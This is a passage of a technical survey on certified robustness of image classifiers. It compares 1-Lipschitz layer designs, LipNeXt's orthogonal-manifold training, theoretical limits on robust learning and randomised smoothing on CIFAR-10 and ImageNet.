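This sum adds the column's squared length to the absolute values of its inner products with all the other columns. If D is the diagonal matrix of the scaling factors, then each diagonal entry of D⁻² − PᵀP is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Because the matrix is also symmetric, xᵀ(D⁻² − PᵀP)x is never negative, so PD never lengthens a vector.

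When the columns are perpendicular, the rescaled matrix is exactly orthogonal. For example, columns (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) become (1, 0) and (0, 1). When the columns aren't perpendicular, some singular values fall below the permitted maximum of 1. The matrix from the earlier power iteration example, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has squared column lengths of 25 and an inner product of 20, so the layer divides both columns by √45. The singular values become 1 and 0.33. Prach and Lampert found that trained AOL matrices end up close to orthogonal.

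The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) applies this rescaling to the residual layer. It comes from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), which aims to unify spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers, CPL and AOL. CPL divides every neuron's contribution by the same number, ‖W‖₂², so one neuron with large weights weakens all the others. SLL gives each neuron its own divisor. Suppose two neurons have weights (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) and no biases. In CPL, the second neuron's contribution is divided by 9, so it can change the second coordinate by at most 5.6%. In SLL, it is divided by 0.25, so the neuron can map the coordinate to its negative.

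### Convolutions in the frequency domain

Because patches overlap, an orthogonal kernel matrix does not make a convolutional layer orthogonal. The Fourier transform gives the singular values of a wrap-around convolution one frequency at a time, and it can also be used to set them. The transform preserves length up to a fixed scale factor, so the whole layer is orthogonal if the matrix at every frequency is unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal. Cayley, LOT and BRO layers therefore transform the image and the kernel, apply their formula to the kernel's matrix at each frequency, multiply the transformed image by the resulting matrices, and transform the product back.

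In the earlier example of the kernel (0.6, 0.8) and a signal of four values, dividing each frequency's multiplier by its own size makes the layer orthogonal. Transforming back gives the kernel (0.3, 0.9, −0.3, 0.1), which covers the whole signal. With images, such a kernel is as large as the image, so these methods do the multiplication in the frequency domain even after training.

Wrapping around also mixes opposite edges of the image. Lai and colleagues reduce this by surrounding the image with zeros and cutting the border off afterwards. Cutting off the border cannot increase the output's norm, so the certificate remains valid. For a layer with different numbers of input and output channels, they cut a larger orthogonal matrix to the required size. The resulting matrix can shrink vectors but never stretch them.

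AOL avoids the frequency domain by computing its rescaling from the kernel values. Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP, 2019) builds an orthogonal k by k convolution from 2k − 1 orthogonal matrices. Both give ordinary kernels that run at normal speed after training.

### Memory and speed

Published results are hard to compare because the networks differ in size and training time. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) gave each method 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, with the same architecture, MaxMin activations and loss. It tried networks of about 1.5 to 100 million parameters, and the last two columns of the table give the certified accuracy at 36/255 for each method's best size. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images.

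| Layer | Training time per epoch | Work after training | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | Near normal for small networks | One convolution | 61.5% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | Much longer | One convolution | 61.5% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | Much longer | Fourier transforms | 61.1% | 75.8% |
| LOT | Much longer | Fourier transforms | 64.6% | not tested |
| CPL | Slightly longer | Two convolutions | 65.2% | 82.4% |
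| SLL | Near normal for small networks | Two convolutions | 62.8% | 78.0% |
| SOC | About three times normal | Many convolutions | 66.3% | 78.4% |

Prach and colleagues recommended CPL overall, SOC where computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where the trained network has to be fast.

Memory limits the frequency-domain methods most. For a layer with 64 channels and a 32 by 32 image, an ordinary 3 by 3 kernel has 36,864 weights, while LOT with ten iterations must store about 168 million numbers during training, by the formula in the comparison. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes.

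The methods with a skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did best, followed by AOL and LOT, which start training from the identity, and then BCOP and Cayley, which have neither feature. This ranking agrees with the theory of Murari and colleagues, but Prach and colleagues suspected that it arises because MaxMin reduces the variation in a signal when it alternates with layers far from the identity. They found no sign that layers which shrink vectors suffer from vanishing gradients.

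BRO layers came later than SOC and LOT. Lai and colleagues compared the three in a ten-layer network on CIFAR-100. At the largest width they tried, LOT took 4.7 times as long to train per epoch as BRO. SOC trained about 18% faster than BRO but took almost eight times as long to classify images.

In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) collected many of these layers in a software library and tested them. They found an error in the published code for Householder, an activation function that several networks use in place of MaxMin. The formula was correct, but the code omitted a factor of 1/√2, which gave the activation a Lipschitz constant of √2. In the worst case, ten such activations would make the network's constant 32 times too large, and a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would be wrong by the same factor. Their own orthogonal convolution, a generalisation of BCOP,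 slows ImageNet training by only about 10%.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Lai and colleagues compiled the following results for networks trained without generated images. The radii are l2 distances. The closest competitor, LiResNet, from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024), uses ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their estimated norms.

| Network | Parameters | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
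|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| LOT | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| SOC | 40 million | 79.1% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 38.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
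| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |

BRONet leads at the two smaller radii. At 108/255, AOL's certified accuracy is 6.5 points higher, but its accuracy on unattacked images is 10 points lower. Prach and Lampert trained AOL with a loss that demands large margins, so the loss probably contributes as much to the difference as the layers do.

The advantage of exact layers over LiResNet's penalty is small. BRONet is only 0.8 points ahead at 36/255, and half of that comes from its loss, since the same network scored 70.2% with LiResNet's loss. In another test, Lai and colleagues kept LiResNet's architecture, trained with generated images and changed only the convolutions. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 78.3% with BRO, 78.2% with SOC, 78.1% with the penalty and 77.7% with Cayley. LOT came last with 76.4%, but memory limits allowed only two LOT layers instead of twelve. BRONet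 keeps a penalised first layer because Lai and colleagues found that this helped training. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore not fixed in advance, and its certificates depend on a correct bound for that layer's norm.

Lai and colleagues also attacked a smaller BRONet with AutoAttack. At 36/255, certificates covered 69.9% of the test images and 76.1% survived the attack. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, and the true robust accuracy could be anywhere in that 22-point gap.

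The protection is much weaker in the l-infinity norm. The larger BRONet kept 21.0% accuracy at 8/255, less than half of what Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept under AutoAttack.

### Does the constraint itself cost accuracy?

A limit on the Lipschitz constant does not restrict which predictions a network can make. Dividing the logits of any network by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz and leaves every prediction unchanged. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune et al., 2022) used this to argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can be as accurate as ordinary ones and can fit arbitrarily complicated boundaries. But the rescaled network may have tiny margins, so the argument does not show whether 1-Lipschitz networks can be both accurate and certifiably robust.

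Yang and colleagues addressed that combination in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) by measuring the distances between images with different labels in several datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were about 0.21 apart in the l-infinity norm, more than three times the 16/255 at which perturbing both by 8/255 could make them identical. A classifier that changes slowly can therefore label all these images correctly and robustly. Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle, and attributed the observed trade-off to training methods and poor generalisation. But their proof builds the classifier from distances to images whose labels are already known, much as Leino and colleagues did for global constants. It does not show that a network can learn such a function well enough to classify new images.

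The loss is one reason training might miss an accurate solution. Béthune and colleagues found that its settings, such as the temperature, largely control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network can give three images logit margins of either (1, 1, −0.1) or (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The first option misclassifies one image, and the second classifies all three correctly and certifies them at 36/255. With two classes and a temperature of 1, the total cross-entropy is 1.37 for the first option and 1.66 for the second, so minimising the loss selects the option with the error. With a temperature of 0.1, the losses are 0.131 and 0.015, so minimising the loss selects the second option.

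An ordinary network can avoid this choice by scaling up its logits, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot do. The loss has a smaller effect in real networks than in this example. Lai and colleagues changed only the loss of a ten-layer BRO network on CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with their own. Certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 29.2% to 32.6%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

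Another explanation is that these networks cannot fit their training data well enough. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that fitting the training data generally seems harder for them than generalising, and Hu and colleagues also saw more underfitting than overfitting in the best methods. To explain this, Lai and colleagues offer a theorem that a network with low complexity cannot have large margins on its training images unless its test error is also low. The theorem bounds the complexity by the Lipschitz constant times the average image norm, divided by the required margin. CIFAR-10 images have norms above 20, so for a 1-Lipschitz network and a margin of 1, the bound exceeds 20. The complexity can never exceed 1, so the theorem places no real limit on such a network.

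Underfitting cannot be the whole explanation either, because if it were, more training data would do little for accuracy. Adding four million generated images to the training set raised BRONet's accuracy on unperturbed test images from 81.6% to 87.2%, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%. At least 5.6 points of the original shortfall on unperturbed images were therefore avoidable even with the constraint in place.

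## LipNeXt and certified robustness at large scale

Until recently, networks with deterministic certificates were small and did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz networks up to two billion parameters, mainly by changing how training keeps the weight matrices orthogonal. The largest network certifies 41.2% of ImageNet test images at an l2 radius of 36/255, and a version trained for radius 1 certifies 22.4% at that radius. Both figures are higher than those of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. However, randomised smoothing, whose guarantee is only probabilistic, certifies almost three times as many images at radius 1.

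### Training on the orthogonal manifold

Layers such as Cayley and BRO compute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters, so training has to evaluate the formula in every forward pass and differentiate through it in every backward pass. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X itself, and its optimiser takes only steps that keep X orthogonal. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices, and the optimiser moves along it. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X, a step works as follows:

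1. Compute S = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX). This is the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG, which corresponds to rotation. The discarded symmetric part would stretch or shrink vectors.
2. Replace X with X · exp(−ηS), where η is the learning rate. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is a rotation, so the product is still orthogonal.

Suppose X is the identity, G has rows (−1, 2) and (0, −1), and η is 0.1. An ordinary gradient step gives a matrix with rows (1.1, −0.2) and (0, 1.1), whose largest singular value is 1.20, so the layer would no longer be 1-Lipschitz. S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the step along the manifold rotates the plane by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

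Computing the matrix exponential exactly at every step would take too long. But large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001, so the exponent A = −ηS is usually small and a few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues choose the number of terms by the Frobenius norm of A:

| Frobenius norm of A | Approximation of exp(A) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | The same plus A³/6 |
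| 0.25 to 1 | The same plus A³/6 + A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | Exact exponential |

Within these limits, the shortest series stretches a vector by at most about two parts in ten million per step, and the longer ones shrink it slightly. SOC needs more terms of the same series because it has to approximate the exponential of a layer's full parameters rather than of a small update.

Small errors still add up over thousands of steps, so at the end of each epoch the algorithm computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. The decomposition is slow, but running it once per epoch is practical.

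Training also uses Lookahead, which every few steps moves the weights to a point halfway between their current and earlier values. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would break orthogonality. For example, the average of no rotation and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector by 29%. LipNeXt instead adds up the exponents since the earlier point and applies half their sum, which in this example gives a 45-degree rotation. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the end-of-epoch correction, and to 72.4% without Lookahead.

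The paper's pseudocode leaves out the multiplication by Xᵀ that makes the exponent skew-symmetric, although the formula in the text includes it. Without this multiplication, the steps would leave the manifold.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

This optimiser handles square matrices. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found an equivalent step that acts directly on a convolution's kernel and keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions and uses shifts to move information across the image. Each block shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, split equally between up, down, left and right, with values wrapping around at the edges. A shift has no weights, and it preserves length exactly because it only reorders numbers.

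Hu and colleagues support this design by proving that a wrap-around convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. To preserve distances, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel is (a, b), a copy shifted by one position overlaps it only where a lines up with b, so ab must be zero. The same argument applies to a longer kernel when the copy is shifted until only the outermost nonzero entries overlap.

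This argument fails if the kernel is so wide that the copies also overlap by wrapping around the edge of the image. The kernel (0.3, 0.9, −0.3, 0.1) from the previous section preserves all distances on a signal of four values, so the theorem needs a limit on kernel width that the paper omits. This does not affect ordinary kernels, which are far narrower than the image. The theorem also does not cover convolutions that mix channels, which can be orthogonal without being shifts, as BCOP shows.

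A LipNeXt block computes

β-Abs( M · Rᵀ · shift(R(x + p)) + b )

R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position, p is a learned number for each position, and b is a bias. R mixes the channels before the shift and Rᵀ reverses the mixing afterwards, so different blocks can shift different combinations of channels. The activation β-Abs takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels, by default three quarters, and leaves the others unchanged.

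With β = 0.5, the activation is equivalent to MaxMin apart from a rotation. For example, rotating (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−1.41, 2.83). Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives (3, 1). After the last block, the network computes the l2 norm of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

Removing all shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel lowered it from 73.2% to 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were.

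### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

The most successful large image networks are transformers. A transformer divides the image into patches, represents each as a vector called a token, and uses attention to replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over inner products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

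A simple example has three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, t and −t, and all learned weights set to 1. The first token's output is 0. Increasing that token by a tiny amount s increases its output by about s(1 + 2t²)/3. The amplification is 1 when t = 1, 67 when t = 10 and 6,667 when t = 100, so no constant bounds it for all inputs. If the size of the inputs is limited, the amplification stays finite but grows with the square of that size.

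Brau and colleagues describe several ways to make a transformer Lipschitz. Replacing the inner product with a negative squared distance makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound worsens as the number of tokens grows. Layer normalisation also needs replacing, because its amplification grows without limit as the variation within a token approaches zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

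### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each test radius, with the EMMA loss and a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius.

| Network | Parameters | No attack (36/255 network) | Certified at 36/255 | No attack (radius 1 network) | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
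| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, the larger LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of a BRONet trained on the same images. It is only 0.5 points ahead of a BRONet also trained on generated images, even though that network has less than a twentieth of the parameters. At radius 1 it leads by 8.2 points, but the only competitor is about a fortieth of its size.

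LipNeXt is easier to scale than its predecessors. On eight H100 graphics processors, the billion-parameter version takes 8.9 minutes per epoch, compared with 10.5 for BRONet. BRONet needs complex numbers for its Fourier transforms, while LipNeXt uses only ordinary matrix multiplications and shifts, and trains in bfloat16, a fast number format with two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

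### What the radii mean in pixels

A 224 by 224 colour image from ImageNet has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. A perturbation of l2 length 36/255, spread evenly, therefore changes each value by 36/388, or about a tenth of a grey level out of 255. At radius 1, the change is about two thirds of a grey level, which is comparable to the change that 36/255 makes on a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values.

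These certificates cannot be compared with results from l-infinity attacks. The standard l-infinity limit on ImageNet, 4/255, allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 6.1. A certificate at l2 radius 1 covers l-infinity perturbations only up to about 0.66/255, a sixth of that limit. But an l2 perturbation of length 1 can change one colour value of one pixel across its full range, which the l-infinity limit forbids. An l2 certified accuracy of 22.4% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on robust accuracy at the l-infinity limit.

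The CIFAR-10 figures also cannot show whether a LipNeXt is more robust than the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255, while the other network has 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The second threat model allows perturbations up to twelve times as long in the l2 norm. In addition, the certified figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the AutoAttack figure is an upper bound.

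### Width and depth

Hu and colleagues studied scaling on 400 ImageNet classes. Each block has two square matrices, so doubling the depth or multiplying the width by about 1.4 doubles the number of parameters. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 1.

| Parameters | 32 blocks, varying width | Width 2,048, varying depth |
|---|---|---|
| About 64 million | 22.9% (width 1,024) | 22.4% (8 blocks) |
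| About 128 million | 24.5% (width 1,456) | 24.7% (16 blocks) |
| About 256 million | 26.2% (width 2,048) | 26.2% (32 blocks) |
| About 512 million | 28.2% (width 2,896) | 26.9% (64 blocks) |
| About 1 billion | 30.0% (width 4,096) | 26.8% (128 blocks) |

Each doubling in size through width added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping at 64 blocks. In another comparison, with the total fixed at a billion parameters, 32 blocks did best, at 30.0%. The network with 128 blocks of width 2,048 appears in both comparisons, at 26.8% in the first and 28.9% in the second. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is unclear whether depth stops helping. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255.

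### Layer type, data and size

Several results on CIFAR-10 help to separate the causes of the recent progress. All the figures in this table are certified accuracies at 36/255.

| Change | Generated images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the worst to the best of seven earlier layer types | Yes | 76.4% → 78.3% |
| From BRONet to a LipNeXt of similar size | No | 70.6% → 71.2% |
| LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters | No | 71.2% → 73.2% |
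| Adding generated images to the 256-million LipNeXt | No → yes | 73.2% → 79.2% |
| LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters | Yes | 79.2% → 81.7% |

Generated images made the largest difference. At a similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The two networks also use different losses, so the architecture may not account for the whole lead. LipNeXt apparently helps mainly by making large networks practical, and less by using each parameter better.

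Enlarging a network without enough data can reduce its certified accuracy. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters without generated images raised certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255, from 45.9% to 43.3%. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, accuracy on unperturbed images kept rising while certified accuracy fell. They attributed this to overfitting on a small dataset and added generated images to counter it. The 512-million-parameter network then reached 92.7% accuracy on unperturbed images, compared with 87.2% for BRONet.

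In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) measured the effect of training set size by training 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs on smaller subsets so that every network used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Longer training on a fixed dataset helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. Adding generated images continued the trend, but the gains shrank unless the network grew too, which agrees with the LipNeXt results.

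The same study weakens the idea that 1-Lipschitz networks are too inflexible. One such network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly with certificates at radius 1, but did far worse on test images. Depending on the loss, a single architecture reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy.

Prach and Lampert give a theoretical example of why robust learning needs more data. Suppose that each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. One more coordinate contains the label, 1 or −1, multiplied by a tiny number. An ordinary classifier can read the label from that coordinate, but a tiny perturbation erases it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule itself. Because the rule is arbitrary, this takes on the order of 2^(d−1) examples, the number of combinations.

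CIFAR-10 seems to have some of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network could still classify 85% of the test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network could certify only 9%.

### A lower limit on size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth fit to noisy data needs many parameters. Take n training examples with d coordinates each and labels that are partly random. If a function with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise level by a fixed amount, its Lipschitz constant L is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at least

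√(nd/p)

About n parameters are generally enough to fit n labels, but keeping L constant as n and d grow takes about nd parameters. The theorem assumes that the weights are not enormous, that the output changes smoothly with them, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens for random points on a high-dimensional sphere.

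The proof starts with a single function and random labels of 1 and −1. Isoperimetry makes the function's values cluster around their average, so they rarely come close to both labels. The probability that the function fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This probability is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

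Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a good robust ImageNet model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called the reasoning highly speculative. They multiplied 14 million images by an effective dimension of a few thousand. The usual version of ImageNet has 1.3 million training images, which would lower the estimate to roughly 1 to 10 billion. The largest LipNeXt is within that range, but its certified accuracy at radius 1 is only 22.4%.

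This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a necessary condition for fitting training data smoothly but does not guarantee that a large enough network will be robust on new images. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one kind of model remains sensitive to perturbations at every size, while another reaches the theorem's limit. Peter also extended the law to data with heavier tails, where the bound is guaranteed to keep its full strength only if the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. The largest LipNeXt exceeds this threshold, with more than 1,500 parameters per image.

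### Randomised smoothing at equal radii

The noise in randomised smoothing is Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ. If the winning class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, the certified l2 radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 1.16. Brau and colleagues show that this is another case of dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant. Whatever the underlying network, the noise gives each class's Φ⁻¹(p) a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so the difference between two classes has a constant of at most 2/σ.

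Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, therefore used a pre-trained diffusion model, normally an image generator, to remove the noise before passing the image to a pre-trained classifier. This certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that denoising errors caused misclassifications, so they fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images, choosing the noise to increase its loss. *DensePure* (2022) instead denoises each noisy image several times and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions.

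| ImageNet method | No attack | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Method of Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 76% | 59% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% |
| *DensePure* | 80.2% | 67.0% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their figures are uncertain by almost ten points either way. Even so, smoothing certifies a larger share of images than LipNeXt classifies correctly without an attack. If each doubling in size adds 1.3 points, LipNeXt would need about 32 more doublings to reach 64%, so increasing its size will not be enough to match smoothing. Better training data might help, but Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

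On CIFAR-10, smoothing and LipNeXt are much closer. Hedayatnia and colleagues used smoothing to certify 69.6% of 500 test images at radius 0.25, while the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 68.6% at a slightly larger radius of 72/255 (0.28). Smoothing is ahead at larger radii, certifying 62.8% at 0.5, compared with LipNeXt's 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). But LipNeXt is far more accurate on unperturbed images, at 92.7% against 75.2%.

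Smoothing also takes much more computation than LipNeXt, which needs one pass through one network. To certify each image, Hedayatnia and colleagues passed 10,000 noisy copies through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and then a classifier with 87 million. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying almost ten times faster by treating the network as locally linear, so its certificates presumably depend on how good that approximation is.

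A smoothing certificate in these experiments also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, though running time is the more serious drawback. Hu and colleagues consider this error rate unacceptable where security is critical, and add that lowering it would require many more noisy copies. That second point seems overstated. If all 10,000 copies agree, lowering the error rate from 0.1% to one in a million reduces the maximum certified radius only from 3.2σ to 3.0σ.

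### A later claim

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) report higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt's in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. Their method, HyCAS, inserts random filters and random attention noise into a network of norm-limited layers and averages the outputs. They report 41.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 and 69.2% accuracy on unperturbed images.

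The certificate assumes that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Dhar and colleagues infer this from the same bound on each block, but the constants of successive blocks multiply, so ten blocks could amplify a perturbation 1,024 times. Without a valid bound for the whole network, the 41.1% does not count as certified accuracy. Their baselines also look too high. They list at least 37% for LOT on ImageNet at radius 1, but LiResNet, which did better than LOT on CIFAR-10, certified only 14.2% in the LipNeXt comparison.
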